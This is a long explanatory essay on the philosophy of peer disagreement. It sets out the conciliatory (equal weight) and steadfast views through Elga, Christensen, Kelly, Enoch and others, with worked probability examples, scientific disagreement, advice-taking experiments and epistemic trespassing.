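The third step treats the disagreements as separate chances to be right. If your 70% instead reflected a single doubt about all of them, you could avoid the conclusion, but only by having favoured yourself before the first race, which contradicts the first step. Suppose you are 70% confident that your eyesight is so much better than hers that you are right every time, and you think that otherwise she is right every time. After 100 disagreements, you would still be only 70% confident that you had the better record.

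The fifth step faces a more serious challenge from Thomas Kelly, which Christensen presents in his own version. You meet a stranger at a meteorology seminar who seems sensible, and you disagree about one claim, then another, then two dozen more that have little to do with each other. It seems reasonable to conclude that he is a poor judge, although all you have done is compare opinions. Christensen explains this with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the rest are so bad that they are right 1% of the time. You know that yours comes from a good publisher. You look up a series of yes-or-no claims in it and in a stranger's almanac, and the two disagree every time. If their errors are independent, the figures work out like this:

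| Disagreements in a row | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Your confidence in your almanac's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 17 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A single disagreement should badly shake your confidence, but several more should restore it. This isn't bootstrapping, because you trusted your publisher before you compared anything. The same is true of the seminar if you already thought a stranger was more likely than you to be hopeless at meteorology. Elga's fifth step therefore holds only if you have no prior reason to think you are the better judge, and he includes that condition.

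David Enoch denies that the conclusion is absurd. He argues that everyone has to reason from her own beliefs, and that someone who trusted her own judgement only as far as its track record allowed would soon have no beliefs at all. Justin replies first that Enoch counts the disagreement twice, using it to lower both your confidence in your opinion and your estimate of your peer. This reply is weak, because one piece of evidence can do both, as the first disagreement between the almanacs does. Justin's second reply is better. You can trust your faculties in general, knowing that they sometimes fail, and still respond when you learn that a particular failure has probably occurred.

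Bogardus thinks Elga's argument would lose much or all of its force without people's intuitions about cases like the restaurant bill. That seems right, because someone who sees no problem in trusting herself more than her equals won't find the fifth step absurd. The restaurant case is more likely to change her mind than the argument is.

### Judging the other person without the disputed reasoning

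Elga's advice to set aside your reasoning relies on an idea that Christensen calls Independence. According to this principle, when you assess someone's opinion to decide whether to change your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your initial opinion. So you can't say, "She thinks it's $45, but it's $43, so she must have made a mistake." Anyone could use that reply against any number of critics, including a room full of experts.

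You may still use facts about your reasoning, such as that you did the sum twice or that you were tired. This matters when you work out the bill on paper, check it, and repeat it several times on a calculator, and your friend appears to do the same but still says $45. Most people think you should hardly change your credence, which seems to show that you are relying on your own calculation. Christensen replies that two sincere, careful people would almost never disagree after so much checking, so something odd has probably happened. You know that you aren't joking or secretly drugged, but you are less sure that she isn't.

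Invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that your friend is joking or impaired, and you know that you are neither. If each of you makes a slip in mental arithmetic once in 100 sums, slips account for nearly all disagreements, and you should be only slightly above 50% confident in your answer. If careful checking reduces slips to one in a million, jokes and impairments account for nearly all disagreements, and you should be about 99% confident. You could have worked this out before you saw the bill, so you haven't assumed that your answer is correct.

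### Does Independence throw evidence away?

Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and one person reaches 20% while a peer reaches 80%. If both then move to 50%, only their initial credences seem to matter, not the evidence.

Christensen replies that equal weight concerns how to respond to the disagreement, which is one piece of evidence. The person who began at 80% misjudged the original evidence, and moving to 50% doesn't correct that mistake, so his credence still isn't rational. The person who began at 20% judged the original evidence correctly and then received further evidence that happened to be misleading. Someone else who had the same original evidence and heard both opinions should end up below 50%, because one opinion would confirm her own reading and the other would oppose it. But the person who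 began at 20% can't count her own opinion as a check on itself.

Christensen compares this to a trial of a drug that impairs people's algebra without their noticing. If you may have taken it, you should doubt your answer to an algebra problem. Someone else working on the same problem has no reason to doubt hers, even if she knows everything you know about the trial.

The reply works well for the person who began at 80%, but less well for the one who began at 20%, who has to give up the credence that the original evidence supports. Christensen accepts this and argues that setting nothing aside would be worse. If two people split a $71.20 bill plus a 20% tip and round each share up to the next dollar, it follows with certainty that each owes $43. If you set none of that reasoning aside, nothing you learned about yourself could lower your confidence. You would have to ignore seventeen expert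 calculators who all got $45, or the news that you had just taken the drug. Even people who would move only a little towards a peer therefore need to set aside some of their reasoning, and they too must decide how much.

### How much to set aside

Christensen admits that he can't say exactly what you should set aside. You can't set aside everything that supports your opinion, because you would have nothing left to assess your friend with. Suppose she agrees that each share comes to $42.87 before rounding up, and still says $45. He suggests that you may use the steps you agree on and should set aside only the ones in dispute. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" is also ambiguous. It could mean the particular calculation you did, or any reasoning of that type.

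The principle also seems too strict for some cases. Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016), as Justin retells it, describes a case in which a reliable source tells Rory that David is at a party and that Peter's beliefs about where David is are unreliable. Peter then tells her that David stayed at home. Rory can surely ignore Peter, but her reason for doing so comes from the same statement that led to her own belief.

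Moon adds exceptions to the principle, while Justin prefers to narrow it so that you have to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt. Peter's remark casts doubt on Rory's belief about where David is, but not on what her source said about Peter. Justin applies the same idea to Max, who is as good as Rory on common historical knowledge but says that the Black Death never happened. Rory may not appeal to that knowledge, but she may appeal to a magazine article she has just read about the plague.

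Justin concedes that it isn't clear what counts as common knowledge, and that if Max had read the same article, Rory might not be allowed to appeal to it. This is a weakness, because most people would think Rory could dismiss Max whether or not Max had read the article. Christensen's explanation, that Max is probably joking or not himself, applies in both cases.

### What Justin defends and what he leaves open

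Justin divides the conciliatory view into four claims:

- Two people are peers about a question if they are in an equally good position to have accurate beliefs about it.
- Your reasons for dismissing a peer's opinion must be independent of the reasoning it puts in doubt.
- When peers actually disagree, both opinions deserve equal weight.
- Evidence that you may be unreliable about a question should affect your belief about that question.

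He defines peers by accuracy so that the view doesn't depend on uniqueness. Even if two peers could disagree and both be rational, they would still know that their counts of the mistakes couldn't both be right. Christensen once linked the two issues closely, but he has told the magazine 3:16 that he now considers them largely separate.

Justin defends the second and third claims against several critics, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who argues that equal weight commits you in advance to treating any two different credences you and your peer might reach as equally likely to be right. Justin accepts this but limits it to actual disagreements, where he thinks it is harmless. Elga's rule is a better response, because the circumstances can include how extreme each opinion is.

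Justin says only that the fourth claim is plausible and that philosophers haven't settled it. You could accept that you are as likely to be wrong as your friend and still hold that your belief about the bill should follow the arithmetic. He therefore concludes that if higher-order evidence should change our beliefs, the conciliatory view probably follows. Some object that the view undermines itself, because philosophers disagree about it. In response, Justin shows only that someone could follow the view and still be fairly confident in it.

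### Why conciliating is required

Fabienne Peter proposed that the duty to conciliate comes from the relationship between peers. She argued that people who deliberate together are accountable to each other, so your friend can demand that you conciliate when the two of you disagree, much as a person whose foot you are standing on can demand that you move. Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue in *Conciliation without Command* that the disagreement matters only because it is evidence that you may be wrong.

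They compare two cases. In the first, Gargi and Maitreyi are equally good logicians. Gargi is 90% confident that a conclusion follows from some premises and Maitreyi is 10% confident, so Gargi should move to 50%. In the second, Gargi is alone and learns that she has taken a drug that makes her right only half the time, however confident she feels. Again she should move to 50%. Nobody in the second case has made a claim on her, so accountability isn't needed to explain why she should move.

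You should also become less confident if you discover that a dead colleague worked on your problem and reached the opposite conclusion, even though she can't demand anything of you. Chaturvedi and Kashyap allow that people in a shared inquiry, such as co-authors, may owe each other replies and explanations. But you could fulfil that duty to engage without changing your credence.

They add that a peer's answer gives you two kinds of evidence. Suppose a problem has four possible answers, 23, 25, 28 and 29, and you choose 28 while your peer chooses 25. Her answer suggests that you have made a mistake, which lowers your confidence in 28. It is also testimony in favour of 25, which should now seem more likely to you than 23 or 29.

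### When you haven't seen the evidence

A bare credence usually provides testimony of this kind, and Elga's rule covers it unchanged. He applies the rule to people whose reasoning you don't know, and Chaturvedi and Kashyap note that his kind of peer needn't have shared her evidence with you. The circumstances you consider can include that she may know things you don't. You then ask how likely the claim is, given that someone with her record and sources has arrived at this credence.

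Independence carries over less well. You set your own reasoning aside because the disagreement casts doubt on it, but it may cast no doubt if different evidence explains the gap. When James said 39%, Jane had no reason to distrust her reading of her own five heads. If she had set it aside, she would have ended at his 39% instead of the correct 83%. In everyday cases, you should set aside your own reasoning only to the extent that the disagreement is likely to come from a mistake by one of you.

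Elga's argument from many disagreements carries over in part. If you and a friend consult separate sources, keep reaching opposite verdicts and never learn the answers, you can't conclude that your sources are better. This supports treating her as equally likely to be right when one of you says yes and the other says no. It doesn't settle how to respond when your credences are 60% and 80%, since you both lean the same way and may both have good evidence.

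Christensen extends his view to two pollsters who survey different samples of the same size and get conflicting results. Both may have reasoned well, since one sample may be unrepresentative, but each should still move towards the other's result. If one sample is slightly smaller, its result still deserves substantial weight. Jackson (2021), in *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*, likewise argues that the other person needn't be an exact peer. You should move somewhat more for someone slightly more reliable than you, and somewhat less for someone slightly less reliable.

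The treatment of absurd answers changes most. A fifth of a bill can't be larger than the bill, so you can conclude that your friend's $450 is a mistake without asking what she knows. A surprising credence about the bakery, however, could rest on evidence you lack. If you are 60% confident that it opens on Mondays and she says she is 99% sure, she may sound overconfident, but perhaps she bought a roll there last Monday.

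## Reasons to hold to your own opinion

Steadfast philosophers agree that two peers are equally likely to go wrong in general, but they deny that this settles a particular dispute, in which one may have reasoned well and the other badly. Most of their arguments, however, assume that you have examined the other person's evidence, which you haven't done when your friend tells you only "80%" about the bakery.

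### The person who judged the evidence correctly

Kelly defended the simplest steadfast view in 2006. Suppose two jurors hear testimony that supports a credence of 20% in the defendant's guilt. One reaches 20% and the other 80%. On this view, the juror at 20% may stay there after they compare opinions, and the juror at 80% should come down to 20% because that is what the testimony supports.

The argument for equal weight relies on the jurors being equally able and having the same evidence. Kelly replies that how well each juror judged this testimony also matters, and here they differ. To trust her own verdict, a juror need only think that she judged better this time, not that she is the better judge in general, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a game decisively.

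Kelly also asks why actual disagreement should trouble you more than possible disagreement. In Newcomb's problem, someone fills two boxes according to a prediction of your choice, and you then choose whether to take one box or both. Philosophers are divided over which to do. If a tyrant killed everyone who favours taking one box, the survivors would all agree, but they would have no better reason for their view than before. Kelly then imagines a world where everyone who studies the problem happens to favour one box. He thinks a student there should reach the same conclusion as a student in our world, because both worlds have exactly the same arguments.

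The tyrant example is weak support for this, since survivors who remember the victims can still take their opinions into account. The other student has learned something that a student in our world hasn't. If many able people thought about the arguments separately and all reached the same conclusion, that is some evidence that the arguments favour it. Even if you know that able people could disagree with you about almost anything, you can still learn something when one of them does.

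Kelly's other worry is double counting. A juror who lists her reasons for thinking the defendant guilty will mention the testimony, but not the fact that she thinks him guilty. If you have heard the testimony and then add her belief as a further reason, you seem to count the testimony twice. Kelly compares the juror's belief to a teenager's age. Insurers charge teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but an insurer that knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove would learn nothing more from her age.

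The comparison works only for an insurer that never misreads a driving record. If the insurer sometimes misreads one, a driver's age is still a reason to recheck a record that seems spotless. Jurors do misread testimony, so another juror's verdict can still be evidence.

### Counting the evidence and the disagreement

Kelly later agreed that his early view was too strong. His paper on higher-order evidence describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, recognises that her proof is sound, and is practically certain of the conjecture. She shows the proof to four colleagues, one at a time, and each of them, after studying it carefully and without consulting the others, tells her that it doesn't work. She should now be less certain, although she was right. She should also have become a little less certain after the first colleague's verdict. If she could ignore that verdict entirely,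 she would be just as confident when she met the second colleague, and could ignore the second verdict too, and so on through the whole profession.

You can judge evidence correctly without being certain that you have. Kelly gives the example of someone who weighs two job offers while drunk. Even if her reasoning is flawless, she should trust it less than if she were sober.

He concludes that both the original evidence and the disagreement count, and calls this the Total Evidence View. The three positions give the two jurors different advice:

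| View | Juror at 20%, who judged correctly | Juror at 80%, who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, by splitting the difference | Move to 50% | Move to 50% |
| Kelly's early view | Stay at 20% | Move to 20% |
| Kelly's later view | Move to somewhere between 20% and 50% | Move to the same place |

On the later view, how far the jurors should move depends on how strong the testimony is compared with the evidence from their opinions. A genuine proof is about as strong as evidence gets, so one colleague's mistaken disagreement does little to weaken the case for its conclusion. Similarly, if a friend claims that your share of a restaurant bill is more than the whole bill, the total is enough to show that the friend is wrong. But if a very large number of peers each study the evidence separately and split evenly, they should all suspend judgement, whatever the evidence supports.

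Independent opinions are rarer than the number of people in a dispute suggests. Kelly cites G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. If a student believes something because her teacher does, her opinion adds little to the evidence you already have from the teacher's.

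Kelly also uses the later view to answer Elga's argument about the long series of horse races. That argument refutes the policy of giving your own opinion a fixed bonus, such as being 70% confident in every dispute that you are right. Kelly proposes no such bonus, since the evidence will sometimes favour your friend. He accepts that if you judged the evidence better than your friend in dispute after dispute, you could reasonably come to think yourself the better judge. Elga thinks that comparing verdicts could never show you this, but on Kelly's view you can also use the evidence.

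The difficulty is how the juror at 20% could know that she is the one who judged correctly. Kelly answers that someone who reasons well often recognises what the evidence supports, and that this recognition gives her more justification for her verdict than the other juror has for theirs. The other juror may feel just as sure, but Kelly denies that this makes the two equally justified.

Kelly may be right about which juror is more rational, but neither juror can use his view to find out which of the two she is. Each will think that she recognised what the testimony showed and that the other only thought she had. A third person who knew what the testimony supported could easily apply Kelly's view, but wouldn't need the jurors' opinions.

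### Two bad judgements that meet in the middle

Kelly's best-known case against equal weight involves two people who roughly agree. Their shared evidence supports a credence of 30% in some claim, but both misread it, and one reaches 70% and the other 90%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. If equal weight is all that rationality requires of them, 80% is now the rational credence for both, even though they reached it by averaging two unreasonable opinions and their shared evidence still counts against the claim.

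Kelly argues that if the opinions of two peers determine what they should believe, it seems that one person's opinion should determine what she should believe before she meets anyone. Any credence she reached would then be rational because she had reached it.

One of several replies from defenders of equal weight, close to Christensen's view, is that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient, so two people who misread the evidence remain unreasonable at 80%. Kelly objects that this oddly makes the juror who started at 20% reasonable and the other unreasonable, even though both end at 50% with the same testimony and the same knowledge of each other's opinions. Christensen can answer, as before, that neither juror can use her own first opinion as a check on itself.

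On another reply, only people who judged the original evidence correctly have to conciliate. Tal argues in *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* that nobody should follow this rule. If each body of evidence supports only one credence, the rule requires people who were right to move towards someone who was wrong.

The case looks less strange from an outsider's position. Someone who hasn't seen the evidence, and knows only that two good judges reached 70% and 90%, should consider the claim probable, and Kelly accepts this. He also accepts that if many good judges independently made the same mistake, it would become reasonable for them to believe the conclusion, even though they all had the evidence. So he accepts that bad opinions can support each other, and objects only to two of them doing so this easily.

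A better reason to stay below 80% is that people who study the same evidence can be misled in the same way. If a confident witness is lying, he may well fool both jurors, so their agreement is much weaker support than agreement between people with separate sources. If two good judges of such evidence often go wrong together, the jurors should end up well below 80%, though perhaps not as low as 30%.

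### You are not one instrument among others

Enoch (2010) argues in *Not Just a Truthometer* that you cannot and should not treat yourself as merely a truthometer, a device with a certain probability of tracking the truth. Many people find it obvious that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own because they compare peers to thermometers with equally good records, which deserve equal trust. Enoch argues that this comparison misleads them.

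Lee's *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide* illustrates the argument with two friends, Lee and Solomon, who taste a chocolate mousse. Lee thinks the chocolate is Guanaja 70%, and Solomon, who has been just as good at this in the past, thinks it is Caraïbe 66%. Lee has to rely on his own judgement to decide how far to trust Solomon, because he can judge Solomon's past answers right or wrong only by his own beliefs. Solomon's new answer seems wrong to Lee, which is some evidence that Solomon is less reliable than Lee thought. Enoch insists that Lee's reason is that the chocolate is Guanaja and Solomon believes it isn't. If Lee's reason were just that Solomon disagrees with him, Solomon could say the same of Lee.

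Lee collects several replies. Fabienne Peter points out that Lee can hold the answer against Solomon only if he can rule out having made the mistake himself. Christensen grants that the disagreement counts against Solomon, but adds that Solomon's verdict counts just as much against Lee. Lee himself replies that people can see this from their own point of view, since he knows that he is fallible and that Solomon thinks he is wrong.

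Enoch is right that you have to judge other people from your own point of view, but that point of view includes beliefs about how often you make mistakes. It also includes how sure you are this time, which would give him a better argument. Suppose the mousse must contain one of the two chocolates, you are 90% sure it is Guanaja, and you know only that Solomon is right about 80% of the time. When he names the other chocolate, your odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, so you should still be about 69% confident. You have an advantage because you know how sure you are in this case, while for Solomon you know only an average. But if he tells you that he is 90% sure too, and you trust such statements from him as much as your own, you lose that advantage even without seeing his evidence, and your confidence should fall to 50%.

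### Insight that you cannot convey

Van Inwagen, in *Quam dilecta*, asks how he can keep believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, "a philosopher of truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability", rejects it. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Van Inwagen's main argument, the Consequence Argument, starts from the premise that you can't change the distant past or the laws. It concludes that if determinism is true, you can't do anything other than what you do. Lewis replied that you could have raised your hand even if the past and the laws settled that you wouldn't. If you had raised it, a law would have failed to hold shortly beforehand, but raising your hand would not itself have broken a law.

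Van Inwagen thinks this reply fails and defends that view in a book of essays, which *Thinking about Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses. But Lewis knew and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. Van Inwagen has therefore suggested that he himself must have some insight that Lewis lacked and that he doesn't know how to communicate.

People know things they can't put into words, as chicken-sexers do, so the suggestion isn't absurd, but Lewis could have made the same claim. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* adds that if you claim private evidence, you are treating the other person as only an apparent peer. Machuca (2024) argues that in real disputes people know too little about their own or their opponents' reliability for self-trust or private information to favour their own side very often.

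If some insights can't be conveyed, that is also a reason to listen to bare credences, because someone who can't describe her insight can still tell you how confident it makes her. Suppose van Inwagen's insight makes his view four times as likely, and Lewis has an equally strong insight for the opposing view. The two cancel, so a third philosopher who knew about both should be no more confident of either view than before. To stay as confident as he was, van Inwagen needs a reason to think that his insight is genuine and that Lewis had none, or a weaker one.

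### When peers reject the equal weight view

Philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement, and the people on each side regard many of those on the other as peers. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, sets out the trouble this causes in three steps:

1. If peers recognise that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend judgement about it.
2. Peers recognise that they disagree about step 1.
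3. So they should suspend judgement about step 1.

This means that nobody who accepts step 1 can rationally believe it while the disagreement lasts, though Dixon acknowledges that this doesn't show step 1 is false. He compares a person who asserts step 1 anyway to someone who says, "It's raining, but I don't believe it."

*Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem* (Gausselin 2024) explains a deeper problem that Elga found. If the magazine *Consumer Reports* tells you to buy only toaster X, but also to follow only the advice of *Smart Shopper*, which tells you to buy only toaster Y, you can't do everything *Consumer Reports* tells you. A conciliatory person is in the same position if her method for forming opinions requires her to hold one belief and also to adopt a rival method that leads to the opposite belief.

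The comparison also needs the premise that you shouldn't believe something while thinking you ought not to believe it. Christensen pointed out that a conciliationist can't easily reject this premise. The premise explains why learning that you may have reasoned badly should change your belief about a restaurant bill, not just your opinion of your arithmetic.

Elga therefore gave up the fully general view and now recommends conciliating about everything except how to respond to disagreement. He argues that every basic method for forming opinions needs the same exemption, since none can coherently recommend a rival to itself, so the exemption isn't special pleading. Littlejohn (2020) likewise suggests that if the conciliatory view is right, it may be right to hold it dogmatically.

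Dixon doubts that conciliationists can answer the charge that their view undermines itself. Some philosophers argue that it doesn't, as Elga does with his exemption, and others accept that it does but think the problem temporary or harmless. Some of their peers reject each of these answers, so a conciliationist should suspend judgement about them too. Dixon concludes that the view is almost certainly beyond rescue and that its supporters should abandon it. Will Fleisher has proposed one way out, which is to defend a view in debate without believing it.

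Gausselin argues that the exemption wouldn't be enough even if it worked. He develops a case from Mulligan in which Tom and Jimmy have studied the same philosophical theory. Tom thinks it false, Jimmy thinks it true, and Tom regards Jimmy as a peer both on the theory and on judging people's abilities. Then Jimmy tells him, "I'm not your intellectual equal." If Tom was 90% confident that Jimmy was his peer and Jimmy is only 10% confident, giving their opinions equal weight moves Tom to 50%. Tom no longer believes that Jimmy is a peer, so he seems to have lost his reason for conciliating with him about the theory or anything else. The exemption doesn't help, because the dispute is about Jimmy, not the conciliatory view.

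Tom can avoid having to follow Jimmy and ignore him at the same time if he considers everything Jimmy has told him as evidence at once. Say that Tom began 80% confident that the theory is false. He would drop to 50% if he were sure that Jimmy was his peer, and stay at 80% if he were sure that Jimmy knew nothing about it. If hearing everything leaves him 50% confident in each possibility, he should be 65% confident that the theory is false. The same method works for anyone who casts doubt on his own reliability, including a man who tells you that he often lies.

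The objection doesn't help steadfast people much either, since their view is just as controversial. Kelly applied his early view to itself and wrote that the many people who reject it give him no good reason to doubt it. He admitted that their disagreement still unsettled him somewhat, but thought it wouldn't if he were more rational. This is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already agree with him. Someone undecided between the two sides has no reason to stay at exactly her original credence when a peer disagrees.

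### Scientists who hold fast

Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, discuss a dispute from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the response team at Imperial College London, disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die and whether strict measures, such as closing schools, would greatly reduce deaths in the long run. Neither gave way. Most philosophers who write about peer disagreement would call this irrational, while philosophers of science often praise scientists for sticking to their views.

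Cocchiaro and Trpin reject the objection that two scientists are never really peers. They argue that no two people match in every respect, so a definition that required this would leave nobody with any peers. They also point out that scientists sometimes act as peers. For example, the experts who assess proposals for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, often settle on the average of their individual scores.

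The main argument for holding to your own opinion is that it helps keep scientists from agreeing too early on something false. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses the example of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and researchers mostly abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be largely correct. In Zollman's 2010 model, each scientist tests whichever of two methods she thinks is better and shares her results with colleagues. If everyone hears every result, a few unlucky early trials can persuade all of them to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Groups found the better method more reliably if their members began with extreme opinions, which took longer to change, or if results reached fewer people. Groups with both features stayed divided indefinitely.

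A community can therefore gain when its members are stubborn, up to a point. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that both norms apply, and that the dispute determines which matters more. If two friends disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover, and can't check, they should conciliate. Two teams with rival explanations of a rare disease may do better to keep pursuing their own explanations until they have more evidence.

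In Zollman's model, the community benefits because some scientists keep testing the unpopular method. A scientist can do this while giving the method only a 30% chance of being better, so the benefit is a reason to keep working on an idea but not, by itself, a reason to be confident in it. Perhaps people rarely work for years on ideas they think are probably wrong. If so, some overconfidence may be useful to science, although it makes the individual scientist's credences less accurate.

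Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, separates two aims. If you want to believe whatever is most probable on your total evidence, including what your peers think, you should suspend judgement when they disagree. If you want your beliefs to rest only on objective evidence and argument, you should keep your view, even if it is less probable on your total evidence. A credence formed with the second aim is much like an independent impression.

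### A credence whose basis you haven't seen

Kelly's early argument doesn't apply when you haven't seen the other person's evidence, because counting her belief is then no longer double counting. His later view doesn't justify ignoring her either. He compares a dispute between strict peers to two conflicting thermometers that you can open up to see how each reached its reading. If you don't know how someone reached her view, and she may know things you don't, he thinks it reasonable to treat both views even-handedly until you learn more.

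Enoch's argument is also weaker here. Lee had tasted the mousse, so he could treat Solomon's answer as a reason to doubt Solomon's judgment. If Solomon had read the recipe, the same answer would be a reason for Lee to doubt his own palate. When your friend tells you only that there is an 80% chance that the bakery opens on Mondays, you haven't heard her reasoning, so you haven't found a mistake in it.

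You may still have good grounds for keeping your own credence, such as knowing that your evidence already includes your friend's or that she tends to guess. But you need to know such things about her and her sources before you can discount her credence. Treating both credences even-handedly also needn't lead you to the midpoint between them, as Jane's response to James showed.

### What people do with advice

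In 2000, the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published experiments in which people estimated the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate, and could then revise their own. Participants gave the advice less weight than their own estimates. In experiments of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice, so someone who says 1850 and then sees 1890 would settle on 1862. When participants could see how well an adviser was doing, advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

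In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick looked at individual answers and found that few people consistently moved 30% of the way to the other estimate, though that was the average. More often, people chose one of the two estimates, usually their own, or took the midpoint.

Two people who move equally far toward a peer's estimate on average can differ in accuracy. Suppose a person and her peer make independent errors that are equally large on average. Always taking the midpoint of their estimates reduces her average squared error by 50%, and always moving 30% of the way toward the peer's estimate reduces it by 42%. If she takes the midpoint on three questions in five and keeps her own estimate on the rest, she also moves 30% of the way on average, but her average squared error falls by only 30%.

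Averaging works well for dates because people often err in opposite directions. If an event happened in 1850 and two people say 1840 and 1870, the midpoint is 1855, which is closer than either guess. If they say 1860 and 1870, the midpoint misses by 15 years, halfway between their errors of 10 and 20. Choosing one estimate works better only if you can often tell who is closer, if one person is much more accurate, or if both tend to err in the same direction.

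Participants sometimes had good reason to favour their own estimates. Like the person who was 90% sure about the mousse, they knew which questions they felt sure about, and usually didn't know how sure the adviser was. But they didn't use this knowledge well enough, since Soll and Larrick found that most would have been more accurate by always averaging. Although these results concern estimates of quantities, and the midpoint is often wrong for credences, they are still evidence that people give too little weight to a number stated without reasons.

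Yaniv and Kleinberger think people favor their own estimates because they know the reasons for them and don't know the adviser's. This makes the habit understandable, but it is a poor justification. If you stay near 60% about the bakery because you can't think why your friend would say 80%, you are treating reasons you haven't heard as if they didn't exist.

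## When one or both people are not experts

A friend who reports a credence of 80% may have good reasons you haven't heard, or she may be guessing, and she can be your peer in either case. Elga's definition requires only that, if the two of you disagreed, you would be equally likely to be mistaken. Two doctors discussing a rash can meet this condition, and so can two accountants, although the doctors are usually right and the accountants may do no better than chance.

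Two people can also be peers about some subjects and not others. Elga notes that you might count an adviser as a peer about arithmetic but as less than a peer about euthanasia. Even if a friend has always been as good as you at splitting restaurant bills, you know very little about how much weight to give her credence in a medical claim.

### What a weak judge's number is worth

Suppose you are 30% confident that a rash is contagious, and a friend says "80%". How much you should change your confidence depends on how often people like her say "80%" about true claims of this kind, and how often they say it about false ones.

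| | Says "80%" when the claim is true | Says "80%" when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Your 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | 25% of the time | 20% of the time | 1.25 | 35% |
| Good judge | 60% of the time | 10% of the time | 6 | 72% |

Your odds begin at 3 to 7. If she is a poor judge, you multiply them by 1.25 and get 3.75 to 7, or about 35%. If she is a good one, you multiply them by 6 and get 18 to 7, or 72%. The midpoint between your credence and hers, 55%, is much too high in the first case and too low in the second.

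If you know no more about rashes than your friend does, you should treat your own 30% the same way. Suppose you say "30%" about 20% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones, so your hunch has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. A pharmacist then tells you both that one in ten rashes like this is contagious. If the two hunches are independent, you multiply the pharmacist's odds of 1 to 9 by 0.8 for your hunch and by 1.25 for hers, which leaves them at 1 to 9. You have given her opinion as much weight as your own, and because the two cancel out, you should both go to 10%.

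### Adding more voters

Asking more people helps only if they are better than chance. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. It becomes almost certain to be wrong if each voter is more likely to be wrong.

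| Each voter is right | A majority of 101 is right | A majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 98% of the time | Almost always |
| 52% of the time | 66% of the time | 90% of the time |
| 48% of the time | 34% of the time | 10% of the time |

People's accuracy falls below 50% when a question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people think Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is farther west. If you knew a question was of this kind, you could still learn from the vote by believing the opposite of the majority's answer.

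Condorcet's condition matters for one objection to the equal weight view, that your own careful thought should count for more than a hundredth of the total when you have 99 peers. Elga replies that a hundredth is right. If 99 people who are as good as you at arithmetic independently get a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident that they are right. This is convincing because people are usually right about sums. On a question that misleads most people, 99 peers could agree for the same reason that you were tempted to agree with them.

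### Experts outside their field

A good judge in one field is often a poor judge in another. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and when medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence.

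On Ballantyne's account, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser plainly lacks the evidence, but it is less obvious why the skill doesn't carry over. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer since the early twentieth century. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot a BB gun at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the change was small. Children who sold food on the street in Brazil could do sums while selling but couldn't solve similar ones on paper at school. In another study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure.

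General habits such as considering both sides of an issue don't help much either, because you need to know the field to know what the other side would say. You may also need that knowledge to notice that your judgement is bad. Ballantyne cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know. Pauling's lack of any visible doubt fits this finding, although some researchers think that part of the effect is a statistical artefact.

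A trespasser's accuracy may therefore fall while their confidence stays high, so their credence alone can mislead you. Suppose a chemist reports 95% confidence in 40% of the true claims she considers in chemistry and 2% of the false ones. In nutrition, she reports it for 40% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. If your own credence in a claim starts at 20%, hearing "95%" from her should raise it to 83% if the claim is in chemistry, but only to 33% if it is in nutrition.

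Many questions belong to several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a geologist's credence about the cause rests only partly on expertise. Ballantyne thinks scholars who answer such questions from one field should usually be much less confident than they are. He considers three ways they might defend their confidence. They could say that the other field has nothing to contribute, as most people would say of astrology, but it usually takes some knowledge of a field to tell that it is worthless. They could say that their own evidence settles the question, but then they have to explain why the debate continues. Or they could say that their skills transfer, but they seldom have a track record in the other field to show it.

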